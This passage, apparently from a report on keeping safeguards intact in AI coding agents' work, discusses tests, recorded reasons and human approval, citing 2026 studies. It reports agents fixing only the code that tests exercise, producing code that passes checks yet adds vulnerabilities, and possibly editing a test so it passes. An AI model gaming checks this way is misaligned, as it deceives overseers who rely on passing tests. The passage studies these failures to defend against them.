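| The company lets the assistant send email | Still passes | Shows that data has a new way out |
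| The assistant stops reading strangers' pages | Fails if someone removes the safeguard, though it is no longer needed | Shows that removal may be safe |
| The record goes out of date | Still checks what the code does | Can mislead the agent |

Tests miss new situations because they cover only the cases someone thought of. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The original developer had solved the problem for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that the tests exercised. Both versions passed, but later changes relied on the wider fix, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines similar security failures, in which an agent's code passed the initial checks but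 didn't achieve its security purpose. In 52 of 170 cases, the repair had introduced a new vulnerability.

A test also has to run to be useful. *TDAD* (2026) found that telling an agent which tests its change might break helped more than telling it to write tests first, at least for smaller models. A safeguard's record should therefore name its test, and so should the instruction file.

An agent could still make the test pass by editing the test. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of programming tasks for agents, checks for this when it grades changes to a program's structure. The travel company could have a person approve any change to the image test. Without the written reason, that person couldn't tell whether the agent had updated the test for a new photo server or removed the protection.
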